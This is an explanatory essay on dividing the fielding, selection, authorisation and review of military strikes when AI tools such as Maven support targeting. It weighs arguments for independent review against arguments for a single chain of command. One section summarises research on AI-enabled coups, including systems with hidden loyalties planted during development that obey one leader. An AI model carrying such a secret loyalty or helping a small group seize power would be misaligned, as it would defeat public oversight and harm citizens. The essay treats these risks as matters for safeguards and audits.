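# Separation of duties and external oversight in military AI targeting

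## Who decides what in a military strike, and where AI enters

Separation of duties means splitting a task so that no single person or body can start it, approve it and also judge the result. Accountants have long relied on the idea. The clerk who receives a company's cheques does not also reconcile its bank statement, and a large payment needs two signatures. Separating duties takes more time and staff, but organisations do it because it makes both fraud and honest error harder to hide.

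A military strike involves four duties. Someone fields the system the force will use, which means buying it, testing it and putting it into service. Someone selects the target, someone authorises force against it, and someone reviews the outcome. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of the work in several of these duties. That raises the question of whether one actor should hold all four, and who outside that actor could check the result.

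Oversight can be internal or external. An internal check comes from someone, such as a second analyst or a staff lawyer, who answers to the same commander or ministry as the people whose work they check. External oversight comes from a body that the military does not appoint, pay or command, such as a parliament or a court.

### A planned strike, from folder to bomb

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting in operations involving several services, gives a detailed public account of American practice. It covers the whole targeting cycle, from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the effect. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up or change during the current period of operations, usually a day. The difference is timing, and the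 U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

The last part of an attack has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a planned target, most decisions come earlier, and the six steps largely confirm them.

Well before an aircraft takes off to strike an enemy fuel depot, for example, intelligence analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system of wells, refineries, pipelines and storage tanks. They assess which losses would hurt the enemy most and how quickly it would repair the damage. They open an electronic folder on the depot, and once the folder meets a set standard, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets.

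A commander who suspects that analysts have misjudged what a site is, or that it also has a civilian use, can ask intelligence agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to vet it. Vetting is optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow their answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A validation board then checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when US forces may fire. If the depot passes, it joins the joint target list. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

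The attack still has to be authorised. The joint force commander is in charge of the whole operation, and the air, land and naval commanders under that officer nominate targets from the list for a given period. Specialists match weapons to the depot's vulnerable parts and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A coordination board then reviews the draft list. The deputy commander, the operations director or one of the subordinate commanders normally chairs it. The joint force commander then approves the list or delegates the approval. If the likely civilian harm exceeds a threshold for the theatre, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

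On the day of the strike, sensors find the depot and staff confirm that it still merits attack. Analysts fix its exact position, positively identify it and track activity there. At the "target" step, operations staff validate the depot again, resolve any restrictions and obtain approval to engage. An aircrew receives the order and drops the bomb, and staff begin to assess its effects.

In US practice, the intelligence directorate and subordinate commands select targets, and the joint force commander or a delegate authorises strikes. An assessment cell designated by the command reviews the damage. Offices in the Pentagon handle fielding separately. But the people who select, authorise and review mostly work for one commander, so the validation board, the coordination board and the staff lawyers are internal checks. Other commands and national agencies can do some of the analysis at the commander's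 request. The CIA comes closest to providing an outside view because it is not part of the armed forces, but it has no power to stop a strike.

### Battle damage assessment

The review of a strike starts with battle damage assessment, a three-phase intelligence review of what the strike hit and what effect it had.

The first covers physical damage. Analysts usually work from a single source, such as cockpit video or a pilot's report. They record a hit or a miss, estimate the extent of the damage, and grade their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible. Their report is due one to two hours after they receive the information.

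In the second phase, analysts assess function, meaning whether the depot can still pump fuel and, if not, how long repairs will take. They draw on every available kind of intelligence, report within four to six hours, and may recommend another strike. In the third phase, which has a daily deadline, they combine results from many targets to judge the state of the whole system, in this case the enemy's fuel supply.

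The main purpose of the assessment is to find out whether the attack worked, though analysts also assess and report collateral damage. In the second phase, analysts should review whether they correctly identified the critical parts of the target, which is about as close as the three phases come to reconsidering whether the target should have been selected. Because analysts measure physical damage against the chosen aimpoint, they can still record a hit when a bomb flattens a building that never belonged on the target list.

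The Joint Chiefs of Staff also do not try to separate the people who review a strike from those who select the target. They advise that organisations which develop targets should also assess them, and that the specialist who first analysed a facility should ideally carry out the damage assessment or contribute to it. This has a good practical basis, since someone who has spent months studying a depot knows which of its pumps mattered. An accountant would recommend the opposite, because the specialist is then assessing their own analysis.

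### A strike decided in minutes

Suppose instead that a drone spots a missile launcher that is not on the day's target list leaving a tunnel, and that the launcher will be out of sight again in 15 minutes. The general intelligence standards are the same as for the depot, but staff may know far less about the launcher when they attack it. They can treat it as a fully developed target once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

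Most of the time saved comes from shortening coordination and approval. Only the joint force commander may designate time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class, and does so after accepting a higher risk. The manual's examples include a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and an enemy leader who has just been located. Once a target is designated, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favour giving authority to whichever command post has the best information. The commander decides beforehand what sort of target qualifies and how much risk is tolerable, and an officer on the scene then decides whether a particular target fits that description.

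An aircraft that carries both the sensors to find a target and the weapons to destroy it may be able to complete the first five steps and the assessment by itself. The manual's passage on such aircraft is not about AI. Short deadlines lead militaries to combine these roles regardless of the technology they use.

### What the law requires of those who plan or decide

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, assigns duties in an attack according to what people do. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who builds the case for a target can therefore bear a duty, as can the commander who approves it. The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out closely similar rules for American forces.

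The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. An object such as a building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, an entry on a stored target list can become wrong even if nobody edits it. For example, a school can become a lawful target when soldiers take up position in it, and may cease to be one when they leave.

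Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. If the fuel depot stands beside a block of flats, the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so American doctrine rules out judging proportionality by casualty estimates or any other purely numerical process.

Article 57 requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down. They must give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

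Much then depends on the meaning of "feasible", which takes account of operational constraints, including time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a force chooses an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for verification, it should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse. This is the reading of an advocacy group that wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and a commander could fairly reply that the enemy causes some of the haste, as with the launcher. The argument is stronger for a planned strike on a building, since the target will not move.

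Article 57 does not require the planner and the decider to be different people, or a third person to check either of them. A force could comply with one officer in every role, provided that officer did the verification properly. Whether a force should rely on one officer to secure compliance is a question of institutional design.

### Recommending a target and choosing one

AI enters the targeting cycle mainly through decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch gives Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet as examples of weapons with AI in their critical functions. Both are loitering munitions, which fly over an area searching for targets. Israel's Lavender and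 Gospel are decision-support systems. They draw inferences from data to classify people or objects, and the strike is a separate step.

The human decision comes at a different point with autonomous weapons than with decision-support systems. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon authorises force against a kind of target, in a set area and for a set period. The weapon then selects the particular radar or truck to strike, and nobody reviews that choice first. With decision support, a person authorises the strike after the system recommends a target, and can in principle reject every recommendation.

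The value of human judgment in a strike depends on the conditions in which the person works. Much of the public debate has concerned autonomous weapons, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that these are only one category of military AI that can affect civilians. The chief worry about decision-support systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Just Security cites reporting that operators of Lavender often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. Human Rights Watch argues that legal judgment requires training, information, time and procedures, and that users who cannot inspect how a system works may be unable to test its output.

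RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. His assurance is compatible with the critics' worry, because a person can make every final decision and still add very little to it.

### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on public demonstrations, press reports, Palantir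 documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe the platform.

Maven is used in nearly all of the six steps. For the "find", "fix" and "track" steps, it combines drone video, satellite images, radar and signals intelligence on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. For the "target" step, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same interface and watch its effects through the surveillance feeds. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary language and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude first provided this function,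 and by June 2026 the Pentagon was describing xAI's Grok as part of the platform.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and comparing output does not show how many mistakes each cell made. Much of the work eliminated was probably drudgery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that collecting data took 97 per cent of the time and left 3 per cent for analysis. But each handover between systems also gave another person a chance to notice a problem, and it is hard to say how much of that checking was lost.

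If the shared map mislabels a building, the analyst who selects, the officer who approves and the assessor who reviews may all start from that label. Maven often made such errors in early tests, where it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. The system has improved a great deal since, so those figures are a poor guide to its present accuracy, but they show why people must actually check the labels.

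Responsibility for fielding Maven has also become more concentrated. From 2022 the Pentagon split it between Stanley's office, which paid for the licences and ran the text-based functions, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform moved to Stanley's office.

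### The tempo in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US-led air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. A strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab that day. In the first 24 hours, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system.

A second figure comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley, whose office fields Maven, which the Justice Department filed in June. US forces sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026); Just Security quote the filing as saying "within 96 hours". The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, had sued over unpermitted gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, and the government wanted the case dismissed partly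 on national security grounds. Stanley therefore had reason to stress how much the technology mattered. Accounts of the declaration differ on Grok's role. C4ISRNET attribute the 2,000 targets to Grok, whereas eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* has Stanley crediting Maven as a whole. Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

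A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 2,000 in 96 hours is one every three minutes or slightly less. These averages do not show how long an officer had for each decision, because regional commands build target lists and folders before a war and several people can review targets in parallel. A good share of the first day's targets had presumably been validated beforehand, so the first day's rate mainly measures how fast US forces could carry out decisions, including some made well before the strikes.

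The later weeks are probably a better guide to how closely targets were reviewed, because by then planners would have used up much of the pre-war list and been adding new targets. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, one officer reviewing every target around the clock would have had roughly four minutes for each. The work could be divided, so the actual review time depended on how many people shared it. These accounts give numbers for targets and munitions but not for reviewers.

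## The case for dividing the roles

If one officer has four minutes for each target, separating duties means adding a second officer who has no stake in the first officer's answer and works from different information. A second officer who lacks either kind of independence adds little.

### Reviewing one's own strike

An officer who reviews a strike they ordered has reasons to find that it went well. A finding of error can end their career or lead to prosecution, and it means accepting that they killed people by mistake. Even an honest officer can distort the result, because much of the evidence after a strike is ambiguous and a reviewer with a stake in the outcome can settle each doubtful case in their own favour.

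Even a reviewer with nothing to hide may miss their own mistakes. An analyst who decided in March that a building was a barracks is likely to look at the rubble in April and see a ruined barracks. The American preference for having a target's original analyst help assess the damage carries this risk.

The conflict of interest also affects the fielding of systems. An office that chose a system and defended its budget has little incentive to record how often the system mislabels buildings.

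A poor review also affects later strikes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail if the sensing is distorted. In a campaign of several hundred strikes a day, a report that wrongly records a success leaves the faulty map or model in use for the next day's targets. How strong this bias is in practice has to be judged from the record of actual military investigations.

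### Different people, same database

Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks, although a clinic moved in two years ago. If the analyst, the approving officer and the assessor all rely on that entry, they will all make the same mistake. Checks that share data, training or assumptions tend to fail on the same cases, a problem called correlated error.

Engineers who design backup systems have to consider whether a component and its backup could fail together. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, multiplying the two gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which they were not. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight because its guidance computer and an identical backup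 had shut down milliseconds apart, each after producing a number too large to handle.

People can link otherwise unrelated components. Downer also describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that had multiple engines fail because the same maintenance staff had serviced all three and left the same oil seals off each. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

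### What a second check gains and costs

Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces hit on the first day in Iran. Assume, for illustration, that 50 of them are wrong, that each check misses 10 per cent of the wrong targets, and that a strike goes ahead only if the target passes every check. One check would let through an average of 5 wrong targets. Two independent checks would together miss only 1 per cent, an average of 0.5.

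To allow for correlated error, let *p* be the share of wrong targets that each check misses. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they always miss the same targets. The chance that both miss a given wrong target is then

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both miss it by coincidence, and the second adds the misses that come from shared causes. With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, the sum is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent, so 2.75 wrong targets get through. When the first checker misses a wrong target, the second misses it too 55 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent.

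Checks also stop valid targets. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 950 valid targets, one check stops about 48 of them and two independent checks stop about 93. The table assumes that wrong rejections are as correlated between checks as misses are.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets passed (of 50) | Valid targets stopped (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 48 |
| Two checks, independent | 0.5 | 93 |
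| Two checks, correlation 0.5 | 2.75 | 70 |
| Two checks, correlation 1 | 5 | 48 |

The first check is worth having because it prevents 45 wrong strikes and stops about 48 valid ones. A second, independent check prevents another 4.5 wrong strikes but stops another 45 valid ones, or ten for each wrong strike it prevents. A correlation of 0.5 between the two checks halves both of the second check's figures, so the ratio stays at ten to one.

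Whether it is acceptable for a checker to wrongly stop some strikes depends on the consequences of delay. A fuel depot can go back to the analysts and onto the next day's list, but a missile launcher may have fired by then. For the depot, accepting ten delays to avoid one wrongful strike seems reasonable, because nobody can reverse a strike.

Much of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the correlation low, which is hard. Engineers sometimes have separate teams design the main system and its backup, but Downer notes that teams with similar training and instructions tend to arrive at similar designs. In experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than full independence would predict. Two image-recognition models from rival companies could likewise share blind spots if the companies trained them on similar pictures.

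A better remedy is to give the two checks different inputs. US Navy navigators, for example, compare a satellite position with bearings on known landmarks. In targeting, a second reviewer would work from recent imagery or reports from people on the ground, rather than from the database entry that put the building on the list. The reviewers' errors would still be somewhat correlated, because an enemy who disguises a site well may fool them both.

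### Fewer people to object

When a strike needs many people, many of them have a chance to object. Some of what they know isn't in any database. For example, a soldier who has watched a street for a week may know that the men who gather at a gate each morning are queuing for bread.

AI reduces the number of people involved in targeting, as the Army's exercises with Maven showed. A smaller group is less likely to include someone who has seen the site or has doubts about it. A ranking algorithm gives a site a score but doesn't indicate that a human analyst would have hesitated, unless its designers built in a way to flag doubtful cases.

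The people who remain must also be able to object in practice. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that American and Israeli operators have formal authority to veto every target an AI system generates, but work in conditions that make real control unlikely. It blames incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability and the opacity of the systems. Its evidence on live operations comes largely from investigative reporting and legal commentary, which are better at showing that the problem exists than how common it is. Of these causes, separation of duties most directly addresses incentives. A lawyer has more to lose by objecting to a strike if their next promotion depends on the commander who wants it than if they answer to someone else.

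### Concealment and collusion

If one office keeps all the records of a strike, it can alter them consistently, so that a destroyed clinic is recorded as a barracks. These records include what the system displayed, who approved the strike and when, the cockpit video and the damage report. The system logs are especially important when AI is involved. An investigator can question an analyst about a decision, but reconstructing an AI recommendation requires the stored inputs and the version of the software that produced it, which an update may have replaced by the time the inquiry opens.

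If a separate body holds the logs, an officer who wants to hide an error needs an accomplice there. The more easily the two can collude, the less protection this gives. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) is the standard economic treatment of this problem.

Tirole's model has a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent who does the work. One of his examples is the military brass, a colonel and a regiment. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor sees some evidence of it and reports to the principal.

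He illustrates the model with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the owner's problem is easy to solve. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

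Now suppose the two can secretly pay each other, and an honest report would cost the worker $100. The worker can offer the engineer $40 to leave out the faults and still be $60 better off, so both prefer the false report. The owner learns nothing from it and would do better not to employ an engineer.

In the military version, the principal is a minister or a legislature, the agent is the targeting staff, and the supervisor is the officer who reviews their strikes. Money is unlikely to change hands. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take other forms, and in a headquarters they might include a good word to a promotion board or help with the next assignment. As evidence of such coalitions, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of the French state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency. Managers there found it very hard to get information about a shop from its foreman,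 because foremen usually sided with the workers.

A supervisor and an agent can also collude before an inspection. *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to let the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. Because the reviewer then never opens the awkward file, there is no false report for anyone to find.

In Tirole's analysis, collusion is easier in long relationships, because people who expect to keep working together can return favours. He saw this as one reason governments maintain independent corps of officials who move between posts. To limit collusion over strikes, the same reasoning favours reviewers on short postings from another command over a permanent colleague in the same office.

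Independent evidence of the outcome also helps. In the factory example, the engineer is useless because the owner never learns which parts were faulty. If the owner could observe something related to quality, he could tie the engineer's pay to it. After a strike, satellite images and survivors' testimony can expose a false report, and a minister can penalise the reviewer who signed it.

The supervisor in the model cares only about income. Many officers care about the law and about the people they may have killed, and would not trade a false report for a favour. The model is therefore more useful for identifying where reviewers face pressure than for predicting how often they give in.

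### Forces that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument from individual strikes to control of the state. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and a leader who expects mass refusal may not give the order. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate. If the systems obeyed one person, a very small group could seize or keep power by force.

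Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly field military systems that are loyal to the leader personally. A developer could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Their proposed safeguards include systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent parties so that no single group has a monopoly.

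The risk of hidden loyalties is one reason to separate fielding from command. A hidden loyalty would enter a system during development, long before anyone selected a target, and an officer approving individual strikes would be unlikely to notice it. Someone other than the builder and the user would have to test for it.

The argument that dividing the roles guards against a coup applies less directly to the software that recommends targets today, because Maven still needs operators and aircrews, who can refuse an order. The argument applies more directly to autonomous weapons, especially in large numbers, because one person can launch many of them. Dividing the four roles among officers who all obey the same president would also do little to stop a coup by that president. To guard against that, at least one role has to belong to someone the president cannot dismiss, so the argument supports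 external oversight as well as separation of duties.

### When more checkers mean less checking

The main theoretical objection to dividing the roles comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged American nuclear sites to add guards. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards can make the sites less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding components or guards may not make a system safer. The first is that an added component can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail, just as an added guard may be working for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The second reason, which Sagan called social shirking, is that each guard makes less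 effort because others are also on watch. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks.

Shirking is the most obvious danger in targeting. An officer who knows that an analyst, a validation board and a lawyer have all approved a target may see little point in re-examining the evidence. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the reason they missed the fault, though the crash alone doesn't prove that fewer reviewers would have found it.

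Overcompensation would mean working faster or nominating targets less carefully, on the assumption that someone later in the process will catch the mistakes. Downer makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew that the O-rings sealing the booster joints were unreliable but was reassured by the second ring behind each one.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, showed that the damage from shirking depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards it reaches zero. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two together are 84 per cent effective, three are 83 per cent effective and five are only 56 per cent effective. Bunn changed one assumption,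 so that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. Total protection then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly after that.

Two guards do better than one in both versions. On these numbers, Sagan's argument is much stronger against a long line of approvers than against a second one. Bunn added that a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, which helps protect against a disloyal guard.

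One careful checker misses 10 per cent of the 50 wrong targets. If two checkers take less care because they rely on each other, but their errors are independent, each could miss up to about 32 per cent before the pair did worse than the one careful checker. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. A modest amount of shirking is therefore tolerable when the checkers use different information, but it can cancel the benefit of a second checker when they share a database.

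Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, found a similar interaction in a computer simulation of a guard force. Shirking alone wasted staff without reducing security, but it worsened security once attackers could also infiltrate the guards. The first result is partly due to the model's assumption that each guard stays at least 55 per cent effective however large the force becomes.

None of these models measures how people behave. Sagan later told a Stanford University panel, CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and had made them both see how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. Experiments with second checkers are a better guide to how much shirking to expect.

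### Who answers for a mistake

Dividing a decision among several people can also leave none of them accountable for it, whereas a single officer who held every role could not shift the blame. After a bad strike, the commander can say that the analysts validated the target, and the analysts can say that the commander made the decision. Both can blame the software, and the office that fielded it can say that the software only makes recommendations.

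A force can divide the roles and still name one person who is answerable for each. Before a strike on a building listed as a barracks, for example, an official signs that the system has passed tests for that kind of target and terrain. An analyst signs for the evidence that the building is a barracks, and a commander signs for the judgement that the attack is lawful and worth the expected harm. After the strike, a reviewer signs the finding. If the building turns out to be a clinic, investigators can ask the analyst when anyone last checked the entry and ask the commander what they did to verify it. Article 57 is compatible with this division because it places duties on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

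This arrangement also differs from the one Sagan criticised. The guards he describes all do the same job, so each can assume that a colleague is doing it. An analyst who is solely responsible for identifying a building can assume this less easily. Some shirking would remain, because the commander has to rely on the analyst's work and will be tempted to accept a signed identification without checking it.

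Naming the people responsible for decisions has little effect unless a reviewer traces errors back to whoever made them. A reviewer who also selected or authorised the target would have to trace some of those errors to themselves. If a force can separate only one role, it has good reason to start with review, which also adds no delay before a strike.

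## The case for keeping the roles in one chain of command

Most armed forces keep fielding, selection, authorisation and review in a single chain of command, which runs from the people who carry out a strike up to the country's political leaders. Defenders of this arrangement accept that people make mistakes and need checking, but they want colleagues inside the chain to do the checking, so that everyone with power over a strike ultimately answers to the same elected leader.

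### Why one chain

President Donald Trump made the political argument in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House order on AI in national security. He traced public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process and ends with the troops. Voters choose a president, who commands the forces through a civilian secretary, and they can vote against the president's party if a war goes badly. They can't vote against a panel of experts. The argument is weaker against oversight by a legislature, which voters also elect.

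The military argument rests on unity of command, the principle that forces working towards one purpose should have one commander with the authority to direct them all. Suppose an air commander wants to destroy a bridge that a ground commander needs for an attack the next morning. Someone who knows both plans has to choose between them. A separate targeting authority could approve a lawful, accurate strike that still ruined the ground attack.

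With a single commander, there is also someone to hold legally accountable. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war by forces under their control, suppress those that occur and report them to the competent authorities. Under Article 86, superiors are liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. This liability, known as command responsibility, depends on the commander's power to act, because it would be unfair to punish a commander for failing to stop a strike that someone else controlled.

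Command responsibility is too narrow to fully support this argument, though. It applies when a subordinate breaks the law, so it does not cover software that mislabels a clinic. The commander's own duty to verify targets under Article 57 fills part of the gap. But a criminal conviction for attacking civilians generally requires more than an honest mistake, so a commander who relied in good faith on a plausible recommendation may never face a penalty. Nor does command responsibility require commanders to investigate their own strikes, so a commander could keep full authority over an attack, and full liability for it, while someone else reviewed the result.

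Defenders of a single chain also strongly emphasize professional judgement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* has an example from Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s above an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy was attacked from four directions in a town. The rules of engagement allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from. He and his wingman held back because no one was being killed, no vehicles were being destroyed, and their 500-pound bombs would also have hit nearby buildings. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

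Few outsiders could have judged that the enemy fire was ineffective or that a better weapon was close by. That is a good reason to leave authorisation to professionals, but a weaker reason to leave review to them, since the only account of the decision in this case comes from the pilot who made it.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to avoid hitting the wrong target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) publicized a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, which warned that careless target development can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

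### Speed against a capable enemy

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy restrictions had limited decisions there more than any shortage of intelligence or technology. His forces could not drop a bomb in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He said the rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and his associates. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Planners told him that getting a target approved in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days.

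Deptula, dean of an institute belonging to the association that publishes the magazine, expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. He welcomes AI tools that look for civilians near a target in a counter-insurgency campaign. He would not use them against an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait or a Chinese missile commander in a deep bunker, where he thinks collateral damage would not be an issue.

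Former heads of Central Command also stress the benefits of AI. Joseph Votel, who led it from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI to help select targets. Erik Kurilla, a later commander, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", ABC 17 News reported.

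CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* applies the argument about speed to fielding. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. It proposes experimenting now in training and exercises, which would still allow a separate office to test the systems.

Separation of duties did not cause the delay in either of Deptula's two examples. In Afghanistan, one general held the power to approve strikes and had not delegated it. For Syria, Deptula blames restrictions that put some targets off limits unless planners were certain that no civilian harm would result. The United States could have delegated the authority or relaxed the restrictions and still had a different office review the strikes afterwards.

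His argument against a second approver is much stronger for a fast battle at sea, where warships are fairly easy to tell from anything else, than when the target is a port or a telephone exchange. An anonymous defence official told the magazine that relying on speed brings "a much higher risk for civilians", and that Chinese jamming could make weapons aimed at military targets hit civilians instead.

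### The checks already in the chain

The American chain of command already separates some duties. The table lists the main checks and what each can do.

| Check | Who does it | Whom they answer to | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to engage | A commander or delegate | The next commander up, and ultimately the president | Can stop a strike |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer on the staff | The commander, and the lawyer's own service | Advises only |
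| Collateral damage estimate | Trained targeting staff | Usually the commander who wants the strike | Cannot stop a strike, but a high estimate sends the decision to someone more senior |
| Legal review of a weapon | Military and Pentagon lawyers | Service leaders and the Pentagon's General Counsel | Can keep an unlawful weapon out of service; no say over individual strikes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three senior officials | The defense secretary | Any of the three can block a weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
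| Operational testing | A separate Pentagon office | The defense secretary, with reports to Congress | Approves major test plans and reports results; cannot stop a strike |
| Civilian harm advice | Specialists at commands and in the Pentagon | Commanders and the defense secretary | Advise only |

Only commanders can stop an individual strike. Everyone else either advises them or does their own work before the weapon reaches the battlefield. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement has remained central to targeting in Iran. If so, commanders and their staff exercise most of that judgement.

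Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. In the US military, these advisers are judge advocates, uniformed lawyers who work alongside the targeting staff and advise on whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with their independent legal advice. A commander can still overrule a lawyer, though doing so is risky if the strike later goes wrong.

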